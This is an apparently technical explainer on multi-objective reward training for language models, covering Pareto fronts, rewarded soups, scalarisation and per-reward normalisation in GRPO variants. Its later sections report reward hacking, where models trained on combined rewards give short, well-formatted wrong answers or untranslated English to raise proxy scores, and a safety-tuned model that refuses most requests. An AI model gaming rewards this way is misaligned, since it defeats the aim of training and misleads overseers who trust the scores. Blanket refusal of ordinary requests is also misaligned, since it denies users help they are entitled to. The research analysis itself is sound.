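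In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of producing a front with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One task had two objectives (helpfulness and safety), and the other two had three each. The table gives training time in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The figure for a single run is the grid's total divided by its number of runs, plus the time for initial fine-tuning.

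| Method | Models trained per task | GPU-hours for all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of runs with different weights | 11 or 21 | 944 |
| Checkpoints along one run | 1 | about 64 |
| Interpolation between specialists | 2 or 3 | 152 |
| One model with adjustable prompts | 1 | 45 |

**A grid of runs** is the most direct method. The developer trains a separate model for each weighting and plots the results. If the weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 runs, three require 66 and five require 1,001. Researchers often use the grid as the standard for judging methods that need less compute, because each point comes from a full training run with its own weights.

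But a dent in the front may reflect a single bad run. On the safety task, the run that gave safety 90% of the weight got a weighted score of only 0.49 (with each objective rescaled to a 0-to-1 range), while a blend of separately tuned models got 0.87. A grid of weighted sums can also miss some points on the front, however small the steps between weights.

**Checkpoints along one run** take little extra work beyond storing and scoring them. However, they all come from training with the same weights, so they follow one training path and may not include the best model for each trade-off. Later checkpoints also tend to dominate earlier ones, because training keeps raising the proxies. This is a serious drawback if the true objective peaked early, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

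**Rewarded soups** need only one training run per objective. Rame and colleagues start from a shared model, tune one specialist for each reward and then average the specialists' parameters. With two specialists, the blended model has parameters

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

and moving λ from 0 to 1 produces a whole curve of models without further training. It isn't obvious that this should work, since a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters. The method relies on the assumption that, for every reward R_k,

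R_k(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≥ λR_k(θ₁) + (1 − λ)R_k(θ₂).

A blended model must score at least as high as the corresponding blend of the specialists' scores. Rame and colleagues argue that this condition is plausible when the specialists stay close to their shared starting point. The condition fails for networks trained from scratch.

Their own experiments supported the assumption. On two summarisation tasks, the soups and the grid produced fronts of similar shape. The area between the front and the ideal point was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for the grid on news articles, and 1.176 for the soups and 1.186 for the grid on Reddit posts.

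Later results are less favourable to the soups. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their grid completely dominated the soups. Kong and colleagues found that the grid reached trade-offs between harmlessness, helpfulness and humour that the soups did not. One of the specialists that Li and colleagues blended refused most prompts, while the other gave harmless answers only 39% of the time. Models this different may not average well, which could explain part of the soups' weaker results, though the experiment didn't test this.

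**A weight-conditioned model** receives the weights as part of its prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) draw random weights at each training step, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and put them before the user's request. The model writes two responses, and reward models score both on each objective. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. After training, users can request a different trade-off by changing the numbers in the prompt.

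Gupta and colleagues traced the front of one such model at 11 weightings. With similar compute, the model dominated every rival except a soup of specialists also trained with online DPO. But a conditioned model may not respond fully to its weights. When training on dialogue used mostly extreme weights, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. Training on summarisation with mostly balanced weights led to responses clustered around a single trade-off. A short or broken front may therefore mean that the model is hard to steer, even though other trade-offs are possible.

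Rewards-in-Context, which needs the least training of the methods in the table, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. When Kong and colleagues requested safety alone on the safety task, the method scored 0.11 out of 1, while the soups scored 0.96. This was a single run, but it suggests that less training can mean losing part of the front.

### Exchange rates and wasted settings

In the example, moving from A to B raises helpfulness by 0.10 and lowers safety by 0.10. Moving from B to C raises helpfulness by the same amount but lowers safety by 0.15. A developer uses a weight to express the exchange rate they would accept, while the front shows which rates are available.

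Kong and colleagues gave their models a question about hacking a computer network. With all the weight on safety, the model gave a bare refusal, which scored 0.79 for safety and 0.30 for helpfulness. With equal weights, it refused but suggested legitimate security resources, which scored 0.74 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. The bare refusal scored 0.05 higher for safety but 0.35 lower for helpfulness. From these scores, a developer can decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile, which would be hard to do from the weights alone.

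Fronts also show which settings could be improved on one objective without losing ground on another. Li and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. On one test set, Safe RLHF scored 5.0 for helpfulness and 1.8 for harmlessness, while their method scored 7.5 and 7.9. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, also favoured the new method, so the improvement was probably not just an artefact of the reward models.

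A model tuned for a single objective can still be improved on every objective at once. In an image-generation experiment, Rame and colleagues tuned one model for one aesthetic score and a second model for another. Blends with 10% or 20% of the second model beat the first model on both scores, including the one it was tuned for.

### When the best checkpoint is not on the front

Suppose the developer also asks people to judge responses from all five checkpoints, without using their judgements in training. The raters approve of 62% of responses from A, 70% from B, 68% from C, 55% from D and 72% from E (these figures are also invented). E, the only checkpoint not on the front, has the highest human rating.

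Every weighted sum with positive weights ranks B above E, because E matches B on one proxy and scores lower on the other. So does any other formula that rewards higher proxy scores. If E really is better, the proxies must have measured something badly or left something out.

For instance, E might be an early checkpoint from the run that later produced B. Further training might have added stock warnings and confident phrasing that raised the safety score without lowering the helpfulness score, but made the responses more tiresome to read. A developer who discarded dominated checkpoints before consulting any raters would not learn this.

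This example also shows the limits of a result about rewarded soups. Rame and colleagues prove that if a user's true reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, and the blends cover the whole front, then some blend is optimal for that user. They describe this as reducing the mismatch between proxy and true rewards. The result helps if the developer has good proxies and doesn't know how much each user cares about them, but it doesn't apply if people value something that no weighted sum of the proxies captures, as the raters do here.

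### Missing axes, noisy scores and averages

A Pareto front shows trade-offs only between the objectives on its axes. A front for correctness and brevity, for example, wouldn't show that the mathematics model's shorthand had become unreadable.

Random error causes a different problem, because it can create a front where there is no trade-off at all. Imagine 20 equally good checkpoints whose two scores differ only through independent measurement errors. On average,

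1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

of them will be undominated. Any front for two objectives slopes downwards, so these three or four points will look like a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. They will also look better than they are, because lucky errors put them on the front. Scoring them again on new prompts would remove most of the apparent advantage. Kong and colleagues guard against such luck by scoring each generation of candidates on a fresh batch of prompts. Their comparison between methods is less secure, as they ran only their own method and rewarded soups more than once.

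Over-optimisation is most likely to have distorted the scores at the ends of a front, because the models there have usually been trained hard on a single proxy. A model with the highest score on any one axis is always on the front (unless another model ties with it), however badly it does on everything else. Li and colleagues' safety specialist had the highest harmlessness score but was the least helpful model they tested. Over 99% of its responses were rated harmless, mainly because it refused most requests.

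An image-captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues gives some support for looking towards the middle of the front. They tuned two specialist models on different measures of word overlap with human captions, then scored the specialists and blends of the two on other measures that neither had trained on. The blends did better than the specialists at the ends of the front. These other measures also compared the captions with human-written ones, so they may share some errors with the training rewards, and the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer captions from the middle.

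Averages over users can hide large differences too. Suppose one model scores 0.80 for helpfulness with four-fifths of users and 0.40 with the rest, while another scores 0.70 with everyone. Their averages are 0.72 and 0.70. If the models are equally safe, the first dominates the second, even though it is much worse for one user in five. Li and colleagues warn that training on average preferences can sideline under-represented groups.

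A developer may not know which groups exist. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) describes Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, which treats disagreement between annotators as a possible difference in values. The method learns several reward functions for different sets of values, without needing to know which group each annotator belongs to. Each reward function could then have its own axis.

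The best trade-off also varies between prompts. A request for help with a weapon needs much more caution than a request for a recipe. Kong and colleagues found that choosing the best blend of specialists for each prompt, rather than using the same blend for every prompt, raised the weighted score by up to 13% on the safety task and 25% on summarisation. Some of that gain may not be real, because picking the highest of many scores for each prompt also selects for the reward models' errors. A developer could check for differences between prompts by drawing separate fronts for ordinary and risky ones.

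### Redrawing the front

The developer in the example can add the human rating as a third axis. No checkpoint now dominates E, because none has a higher human rating, and all five checkpoints are on the new front. Adding an axis never removes a model from the front, except when models tie on all the old axes, so a front with many axes may include nearly every candidate. Developers are then less likely to discard a good model too soon, but the front gives them little help in choosing between candidates.

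Hypervolume doesn't help much here either. In three dimensions, the five checkpoints have a hypervolume of about 0.509, and E contributes only 0.008 of that. A developer who looked only at the total would barely notice E, the checkpoint that people liked best, so it is better to inspect the individual points.

The ratings also need error bars. If people judge 200 responses from each checkpoint and the judgements are independent, the standard error of an approval rate p is √(p(1 − p)/200). A range of about two standard errors on either side of p gives a 95% interval.

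| Checkpoint | Approval rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55–0.69 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.64–0.76 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.62–0.74 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.48–0.62 |
| E | 0.72 | 0.66–0.78 |

D is very probably worse than E, despite having the highest helpfulness score. But E's lead over B is only 0.02, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.045. The developer would need about 4,100 judgements of each checkpoint to make the lead twice its standard error. Having raters compare both models' responses to the same prompts would probably reduce that number, because some prompts are harder for every model. Until it has that data, B may be the more sensible choice, because people might rate it as highly as E and its safety score is 0.20 higher, which matters if raters tend to miss rare but serious failures.

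The proxy scores also have errors, which affect which checkpoints dominate which. To show this, the developer can draw a new set of test prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the front. After a thousand redraws, the developer can report how often each checkpoint was undominated. This captures variation from the choice of prompts but not from training, which takes several runs with the same settings to measure. It also can't reveal an error that affects every prompt in the same way, such as a reward model's bias towards long answers.

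Published comparisons have begun to use separate evaluators. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can hack the rewards it trains on, so they had another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judge 1,000 responses. For each prompt, a method won only if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, which is a test of dominance. Their method beat every rival, but the closest rival was now a weight-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning, not the soup of online-DPO specialists that had come closest on the original front.

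Li and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between two variants of their own method. On one test set, the variants had almost identical average scores from the training rewards (11.19 and 11.23), but GPT-4o clearly favoured one of them. But GPT-4o judged harmlessness on only 83 prompts. With so few, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a small difference between methods is weak evidence that one is better. GPT-4o is also a proxy, like the gold model that Gao and colleagues used.

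### Who should choose the trade-off?

Peter Vamplew and colleagues have argued that aligning AI with human values is inherently a multi-objective problem, so developers should keep the objectives separate for as long as possible instead of combining them into one reward before training. Building on this argument, Rame and colleagues say that choosing the weights in advance leaves engineers to settle questions of value and makes the decision less transparent. If people choose after training, they can see what they would give up with each option. Paunova adds that combining objectives into a single reward always sets priorities between them, often unintentionally.

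Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. A combined reward can rise while safety falls if helpfulness rises enough to compensate, but a developer with both scores can see the fall. If a proxy later proves faulty, the developer can replace that axis and compare the saved models again. A record of combined rewards may not contain enough information to do this.

The main objection is that somebody must still choose a point, because a deployed model has one set of behaviours for any given request. That choice implies a view about the relative importance of the objectives. Suppose the developer picks B from the front and values the two scores in fixed proportions. Preferring B to A implies that a unit of helpfulness is worth at least as much as a unit of safety, and preferring B to C implies that it is worth at most 1.5 times as much. The developer has therefore committed to a range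 of weights without stating one.

The methods for producing fronts also use combined rewards. A grid uses a different weighted sum in each run, and a weight-conditioned model uses one to determine which response is preferred. Rewarded soups train each specialist on one reward, but selecting a blend then requires some overall measure of what the user wants. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about when to combine the scores and who should do it.

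The case for waiting is strong when objectives really conflict and people want different things, but weaker when the proxies are faulty. A user could make a careful, well-informed choice among A, B, C and D, but E would not be on the list.

Letting users choose also carries risks. With all the weight on helpfulness, Kong and colleagues' model gave practical advice in answer to the question about hacking a network, which scored 0.91 on the helpfulness proxy. They warn that anyone with access to the specialists and the front could easily select a less safe model. Rame and colleagues worry that personalised models could reinforce users' biases, and support personalisation within limits, perhaps set by carefully inspected specialists. Users would then choose among the trade-offs the developer decided to offer.

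## What do fixed weights do during training?

Developers who tune on several rewards usually give each one a fixed weight for the whole run. Some trade-offs may be out of reach whatever the weights, but people often overstate this problem, at least for models that choose their responses at random. A more practical worry is that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so a reward's effective weight may differ from the one the developer set, and on some prompts the set weight has no effect.

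### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can reach

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average correctness on the horizontal axis and its average brevity on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. The best policy for those weights is the last point the line touches as it moves up and to the right. Mathematicians call the line in this final position a *supporting line*. Changing the weights tilts the line, so the last point it touches may be a different policy.

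If the front bulges outwards everywhere, tilting the line can make it rest on any point of the front. If the front has a dent, the line rests on the points at either side and never touches those in between. This is the basis for the common claim that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex (dented) parts of a Pareto front.

Maximising a weighted sum can miss policies on the Pareto front. Suppose a thorough policy scores (1, 0) for correctness and brevity, a terse policy scores (0, 1) and a compromise policy scores (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. With a weight of w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the compromise.

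But the developer could also toss a coin for each prompt, using the thorough policy on heads and the terse policy on tails. The average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. Once coin tosses are allowed, the compromise that the fixed weights miss is therefore no longer on the Pareto front.

This holds well beyond the example. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average scores of stochastic policies (those that may act at random) form a convex set, which has no dents. The set is convex because mixing two policies at random mixes their average scores in the same proportions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, added that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy therefore maximises some weighted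 sum in which all the weights are positive.

The guarantee fails for deterministic policies, which always respond to a situation in the same way. The three policies without the coin are an example. A language model is stochastic if it samples its tokens and deterministic if it always picks the most probable one. Choosing a single checkpoint from a Pareto front is also deterministic. The common claim is therefore correct for a developer who ranks saved models by a weighted sum, but wrong as a general statement about training with fixed weights.

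*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains a further condition on the result for positive weights: an action must have the same consequences under every objective, as when several scoring procedures grade the same responses. The condition fails if a developer measures helpfulness with ordinary users and safety with simulated attackers, who reply differently to the same message. Weighted sums can still reach every Pareto-optimal policy in that case if policies may use the whole conversation history, but finding the best policy for given weights can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

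The coin toss is better only on average, though. Each question gets either a long right answer or a short wrong one. If an answer is useful only to the extent that it is both right and short, every response from the coin toss is useless, while a compromise policy that scores 0.4 on both measures every time has some use. The theorems are about average proxy scores, so a developer whose true objective depends on combining qualities in the same response needs to reward the combination.

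### Why weights give poor control

A policy can maximise a weighted sum even when the developer can't select it by choosing weights. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 0.5, but so do the thorough policy, the terse policy and every other mixture of the two. If the weight on correctness moves to 0.51, only the thorough policy maximises the sum, and at 0.49 only the terse policy does, so no weight selects (0.5, 0.5) alone. Qiu and colleagues use a similar example, with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), to argue that linear weights can give poor control even when every point on the front maximises some weighted sum.

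A KL penalty makes the change more gradual. If the starting model uses the thorough and terse policies equally often, and training subtracts 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reward, the best mixture uses the thorough policy 50% of the time at a weight of 0.5, 73% at 0.55 and 88% at 0.6. Most of the shift from terse to thorough still happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and a weaker penalty would narrow this window. A developer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 could easily conclude that the front has a gap in the middle.

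*Tchebycheff scalarisation* gives better control. It looks at how far a policy falls short of the best possible score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and then minimises the largest result. In the version from Qiu and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

the maximum over k of λ_k (J_k* + ι − J_k(π)),

where J_k(π) is the policy's average score on objective k, J_k* is the best average score that any policy achieves on it, λ_k is the weight and ι is a very small positive number. The table compares the two rules at equal weights of 0.5, ignoring ι. The best policy has the highest weighted sum or the lowest shortfall.

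| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Terse | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Among the three deterministic policies, the Tchebycheff rule selects the compromise for any weight on correctness between 0.375 and 0.625. If the developer also allows random mixtures, the rule selects the coin toss instead. The weights then control the mixture directly. For example, a weight of 0.6 on correctness selects the mixture that uses the thorough policy 60% of the time.

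This assumes that the developer applies the rule to average scores. Applying it to each response separately gives a different result, because every response from the coin toss falls short by 1 on one objective, which is a weighted shortfall of 0.5. The compromise then beats even random mixtures. With a weighted sum, averaging before or after adding gives the same result.

The Tchebycheff rule also has drawbacks. The developer must know or estimate the best achievable score on each objective, which may take a separate training run for each one. The formula changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst, which makes it harder to optimise. If several policies tie, the rule can return a dominated one. Qiu and colleagues give algorithms with guarantees and a smoothed version of the rule, but only for stochastic policies in problems with finitely many situations and actions.

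### What remains unknown for neural networks

The theorems cover every possible policy, but a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them. A single network may not be able to reproduce a policy that chooses between two other networks by coin toss, and gradient descent may not find the right parameters even if they exist. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the problem is typically non-convex when the policy is a vector of parameters. Researchers in this area often settle for points that are Pareto stationary. For example, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) rule to explore them.

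None of this work establishes whether the fronts that large language models reach under gradient descent have dents. If a grid of runs with different weights leaves a gap, the network may be unable to represent the missing trade-offs, training may have got stuck, or the best policy may jump from one side of the gap to the other as the weights change. A developer could test the first explanation by training with the Tchebycheff rule aimed at the gap. If that run reaches a missing trade-off, the network can represent it, but a failed run wouldn't prove that it can't. A developer who cares only about averages can fill the gap by serving the models on either side of it at random.

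### How variation changes a channel's pull

Even if some set of weights would give the right trade-off, the training algorithm may not apply them as written. GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so a channel that gives every response the same score contributes nothing, whatever its weight. A channel whose scores vary widely can dominate.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a channel's pull by the correlation between its rewards and the resulting advantages. In a large group, the correlation for channel k is

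(σ_k² + C_k) / (σ σ_k),

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the channel's reward after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward and C_k is the sum of the channel's covariances with the other channels. If the channels are unrelated, C_k is zero and the pull is just σ_k/σ. In one simulation, they gave two unrelated rewards standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. The rewards had equal weights, but the quieter one had little influence.

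Conflict between the rewards can make this worse. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the formula gives the noisier one a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage and the quieter one a correlation of −0.33. Training would then tend to lower the quieter reward, even though its weight is positive.

Each reward's pull also changes as the model learns. A reward of 1 or 0 that a fraction p of responses earn has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For example, suppose a model starts with 10% of its responses right and 25% short, and the weights are 1 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity. If these rates are the same for every prompt, correctness begins with about 1.4 times the pull of brevity. Once 50% of the responses are right and 98% are short, it has about 7 times the pull, roughly a fivefold change even though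 the weights stayed fixed.

### A weight that cancels out

An extreme case arises on problems that the model can't yet solve. Suppose that the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem and that none of them is correct. The brevity reward is 1 for a response under some length limit and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight are short enough. If the brevity weight is w, two responses have a total reward of w and six have a total of zero. The group's mean is w/4 and its standard deviation is w√(¼ × ¾), or about 0.433w, so the advantage of each short response is

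(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w ≈ 1.73.

The weight cancels, so each short response gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the developer sets the weight to 0.5 or 0.1. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 1.62, but the weight still cancels.) The table compares this group with one in which a single long response is correct.

| Group | Response | Advantage (brevity weight 0.5) | Advantage (brevity weight 0.1) |
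|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | Wrong, short | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| None correct | Wrong, long | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| One correct | Right, long | +2.12 | +2.62 |
| One correct | Wrong, short | +0.71 | −0.15 |
| One correct | Wrong, long | −0.71 | −0.46 |

When one response in the group is correct, the weight works roughly as the developer intended. A heavy brevity weight makes short wrong answers more probable, while a light one makes them less probable. When no response is correct, training pushes the model strongly towards short wrong answers at either weight.

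Groups with no correct response can be common. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 43% of groups of eight will contain no correct response. Updates from these groups change the parameters that the model uses on every other problem, so the model may learn to stop early on problems that it could have solved with more working. The weight also cancels when all eight responses are correct, but the developer is then more likely to have wanted the push towards brevity.

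One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Short responses in the group with no correct answers would then get advantages of 0.375 and 0.075, in proportion to the two weights. But a channel with widely varying scores can still dominate, and the change can cause other problems. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for using the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the right format on the test set 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.

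### Normalising each channel separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO both rescale each reward before combining it with the others. GDPO works in three steps:

1. For each channel, subtract the group's mean reward on that channel and divide by the group's standard deviation on that channel.
2. Multiply each result by the channel's weight and add the results for each response.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, and divide by their standard deviation.

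Step 3 keeps advantages on a similar scale no matter how many channels the developer adds. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

In the group with no correct responses, the correctness channel now contributes nothing, and the brevity channel gives each short response 1.73 times the brevity weight. After step 2, this is 0.87 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.17 at a weight of 0.1, so the weight matters again. Step 3 rescales every group in the batch by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the groups compare. The weight would cancel again only if no channel except brevity varied anywhere in the batch.

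MO-GRPO performs step 1 and then adds the results. If the K channels are unrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks the responses. This is convenient when a developer combines reward models with arbitrary scales. However, weighting a reward before normalising therefore has no effect, so a developer who cares more about one objective must apply the weight afterwards, as GDPO does.

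Liu and colleagues give a different reason for normalising each reward separately. In a group of two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though a total of 2 means the response succeeded on both. GDPO gives that response twice the advantage of one with a total of 1. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to graded rewards for image captions and prove that any rule that adds the rewards first treats responses with equal totals identically.

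Responses with equal totals should have equal advantages if the weights express how much of one quality the developer would give up for another, because the responses are then equally good. The case for normalising each reward separately is stronger when the rewards have arbitrary scales and the developer doesn't know how much of one quality to trade for another.

### Experiments with MO-GRPO and GDPO

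Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on an artificial problem with 50 actions. Three rewards reflected each action's value, with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 or 0.1. One of the two less noisy rewards also partly opposed the noisiest. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The problem suits normalisation because the reward that varied most was also the least informative.

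In more realistic experiments, they trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. In their training curves, the readability score varied more between responses than the accuracy score did. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually Japanese altogether. In one example, it returned an English sentence and got a readability score of 0.99.

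With MO-GRPO, the same model scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, the MO-GRPO translations beat the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the other two models and in translation into Chinese.

These win rates are useful because they come from a separate evaluator, but they are hard to reconcile with the training rewards. MO-GRPO raised a Qwen model's Japanese readability score by only 0.01 and left its accuracy score unchanged, yet its translations won 89% of the comparisons. Either the translations improved in ways that neither proxy measured, or the judge's choices depended on some other feature of the text. Ratings from Japanese readers would help show which.

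In the most relevant GDPO experiment, three models were rewarded for solving mathematics problems and for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
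| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO dominated GRPO on this test for all three models and was up to 6.3 percentage points more accurate. But both methods made responses shorter and less accurate than the original models'. On easier tests the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

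GDPO also worked with three rewards. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that pass tests, stay short and run without errors. Adding the reward for error-free code cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5% on one test set, where the share of tests passed barely changed (65.8% to 65.6%). On another set, the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

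These tests measure much the same things as the training rewards. They show that GDPO often finds a better trade-off among the proxies, but they don't show that students or programmers would prefer the results.

### What normalisation leaves unsolved

Fixed weights still don't reliably control the outcome. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. For both GRPO and GDPO, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to length being easier to learn than correctness, since the smallest model learned to stay under the limit within about 100 steps, long before it made much progress on correctness.

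GDPO's normalisation may contribute to the problem, because it penalises each violation more heavily as violations become rarer. When 15 of 16 responses are under the length limit, the standard deviation of the length reward is small, so the one long response gets a normalised score of about −3.9. Halving the weight still leaves a heavy penalty of about −1.9.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself to give credit for length only if the answer was also correct. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long responses, as a developer would expect.

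Separate normalisation can also reverse the developer's priorities on particular prompts, because the relative influence of each quality then depends on how common it is in the group of responses. Suppose that four of eight responses are long and right, two are short and wrong, and two are long and wrong, with weights of 1 on correctness and 0.9 on brevity. A plain weighted sum scores the long right answers 1 and the short wrong ones 0.9. After normalisation but before weighting, right and wrong answers differ by 2 standard deviations, while short and long ones differ by 2.3, because fewer responses are short than right. With the weights applied, the short wrong answers get an advantage of 0.56 and the long right ones 0.48.

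Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. A reward model will give slightly different scores to eight equally clear responses. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these scores turns the differences into full-sized advantages, so the policy learns from random error. Ordinary GRPO would mostly ignore such small differences as long as another channel varied more.

Balancing the rewards doesn't fix flaws in the rewards themselves. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, rewarding them for agreement between sampled answers and for confidence in their own tokens. When the rewards were added before normalising, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the gradient as the agreement reward. Normalising them separately reduced this imbalance, but the model still degenerated after about 240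 steps unless the researchers added another penalty. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that even when every reward is legitimate, training can collapse towards the easier one, whether the rewards are combined using MO-GRPO or simply summed.

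## Can sound metrics go wrong merely by being added together?

Sound metrics can go wrong when added together if one is much easier to satisfy than another. The model learns the easy one first and may then stop producing the responses it needs to learn the hard one. The combined reward keeps rising while the main task gets worse. Ichihara et al. and Liu et al. had both seen GRPO favour one reward over another, and two papers from autumn 2026 study the failure directly. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan et al., 2026) tracks it over a training run. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li et al. prove that it must happen in a simple model, then try to reproduce it with several aggregation rules.

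### Five steps of a training run

Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train language models on mathematics problems with three rewards, each between 0 and 1 and each with a weight of 1:

- **Accuracy** is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer.
- **Format** is 1 if the response consists of a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer.
- **Length** is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stops.

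Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. A developer watching only the combined reward would have seen it improve by more than a third. Responses also became much shorter on average, and the typical response was now a wrong answer in the right format.

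The length reward didn't directly favour such short responses, since a 100-token response earned no more than a 2,800-token one. But a response that hits the limit before finishing its answer loses both the format and length rewards, and a short response avoids that risk. Because the two rewards overlapped in this way, equal weighting may in effect have counted finishing in time twice and correctness only once. After training with equal weights, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 94.4 out of 100 for format and 94.2 for length on three sets of test problems (MATH-500, AMC and AIME).

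The same model's average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it, and its accuracy on AIME, the hardest set, fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. But DeepSeek-Math-7B's average rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same equal weights. The training algorithm also mattered. The Qwen model still scored 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. These are mostly single runs, so they don't show how often the collapse happens, but they suggest that adding the rewards was only part of the cause.

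### How different responses get the same score

A response's *reward profile* is its list of separate scores. With equal weights, the profiles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all add up to 1, so GRPO treats a right answer the same as a wrong one that scores only for its length. Yuan and colleagues call this *profile aliasing*. They also tried a fixed weight of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.75 on each of the others. The table gives the totals for some possible responses.

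| Response | Accuracy, format, length | Equal weights | Weights of 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted, within the limit | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Right, badly formatted, within the limit | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Wrong, well formatted, within the limit | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Right, badly formatted, too long | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

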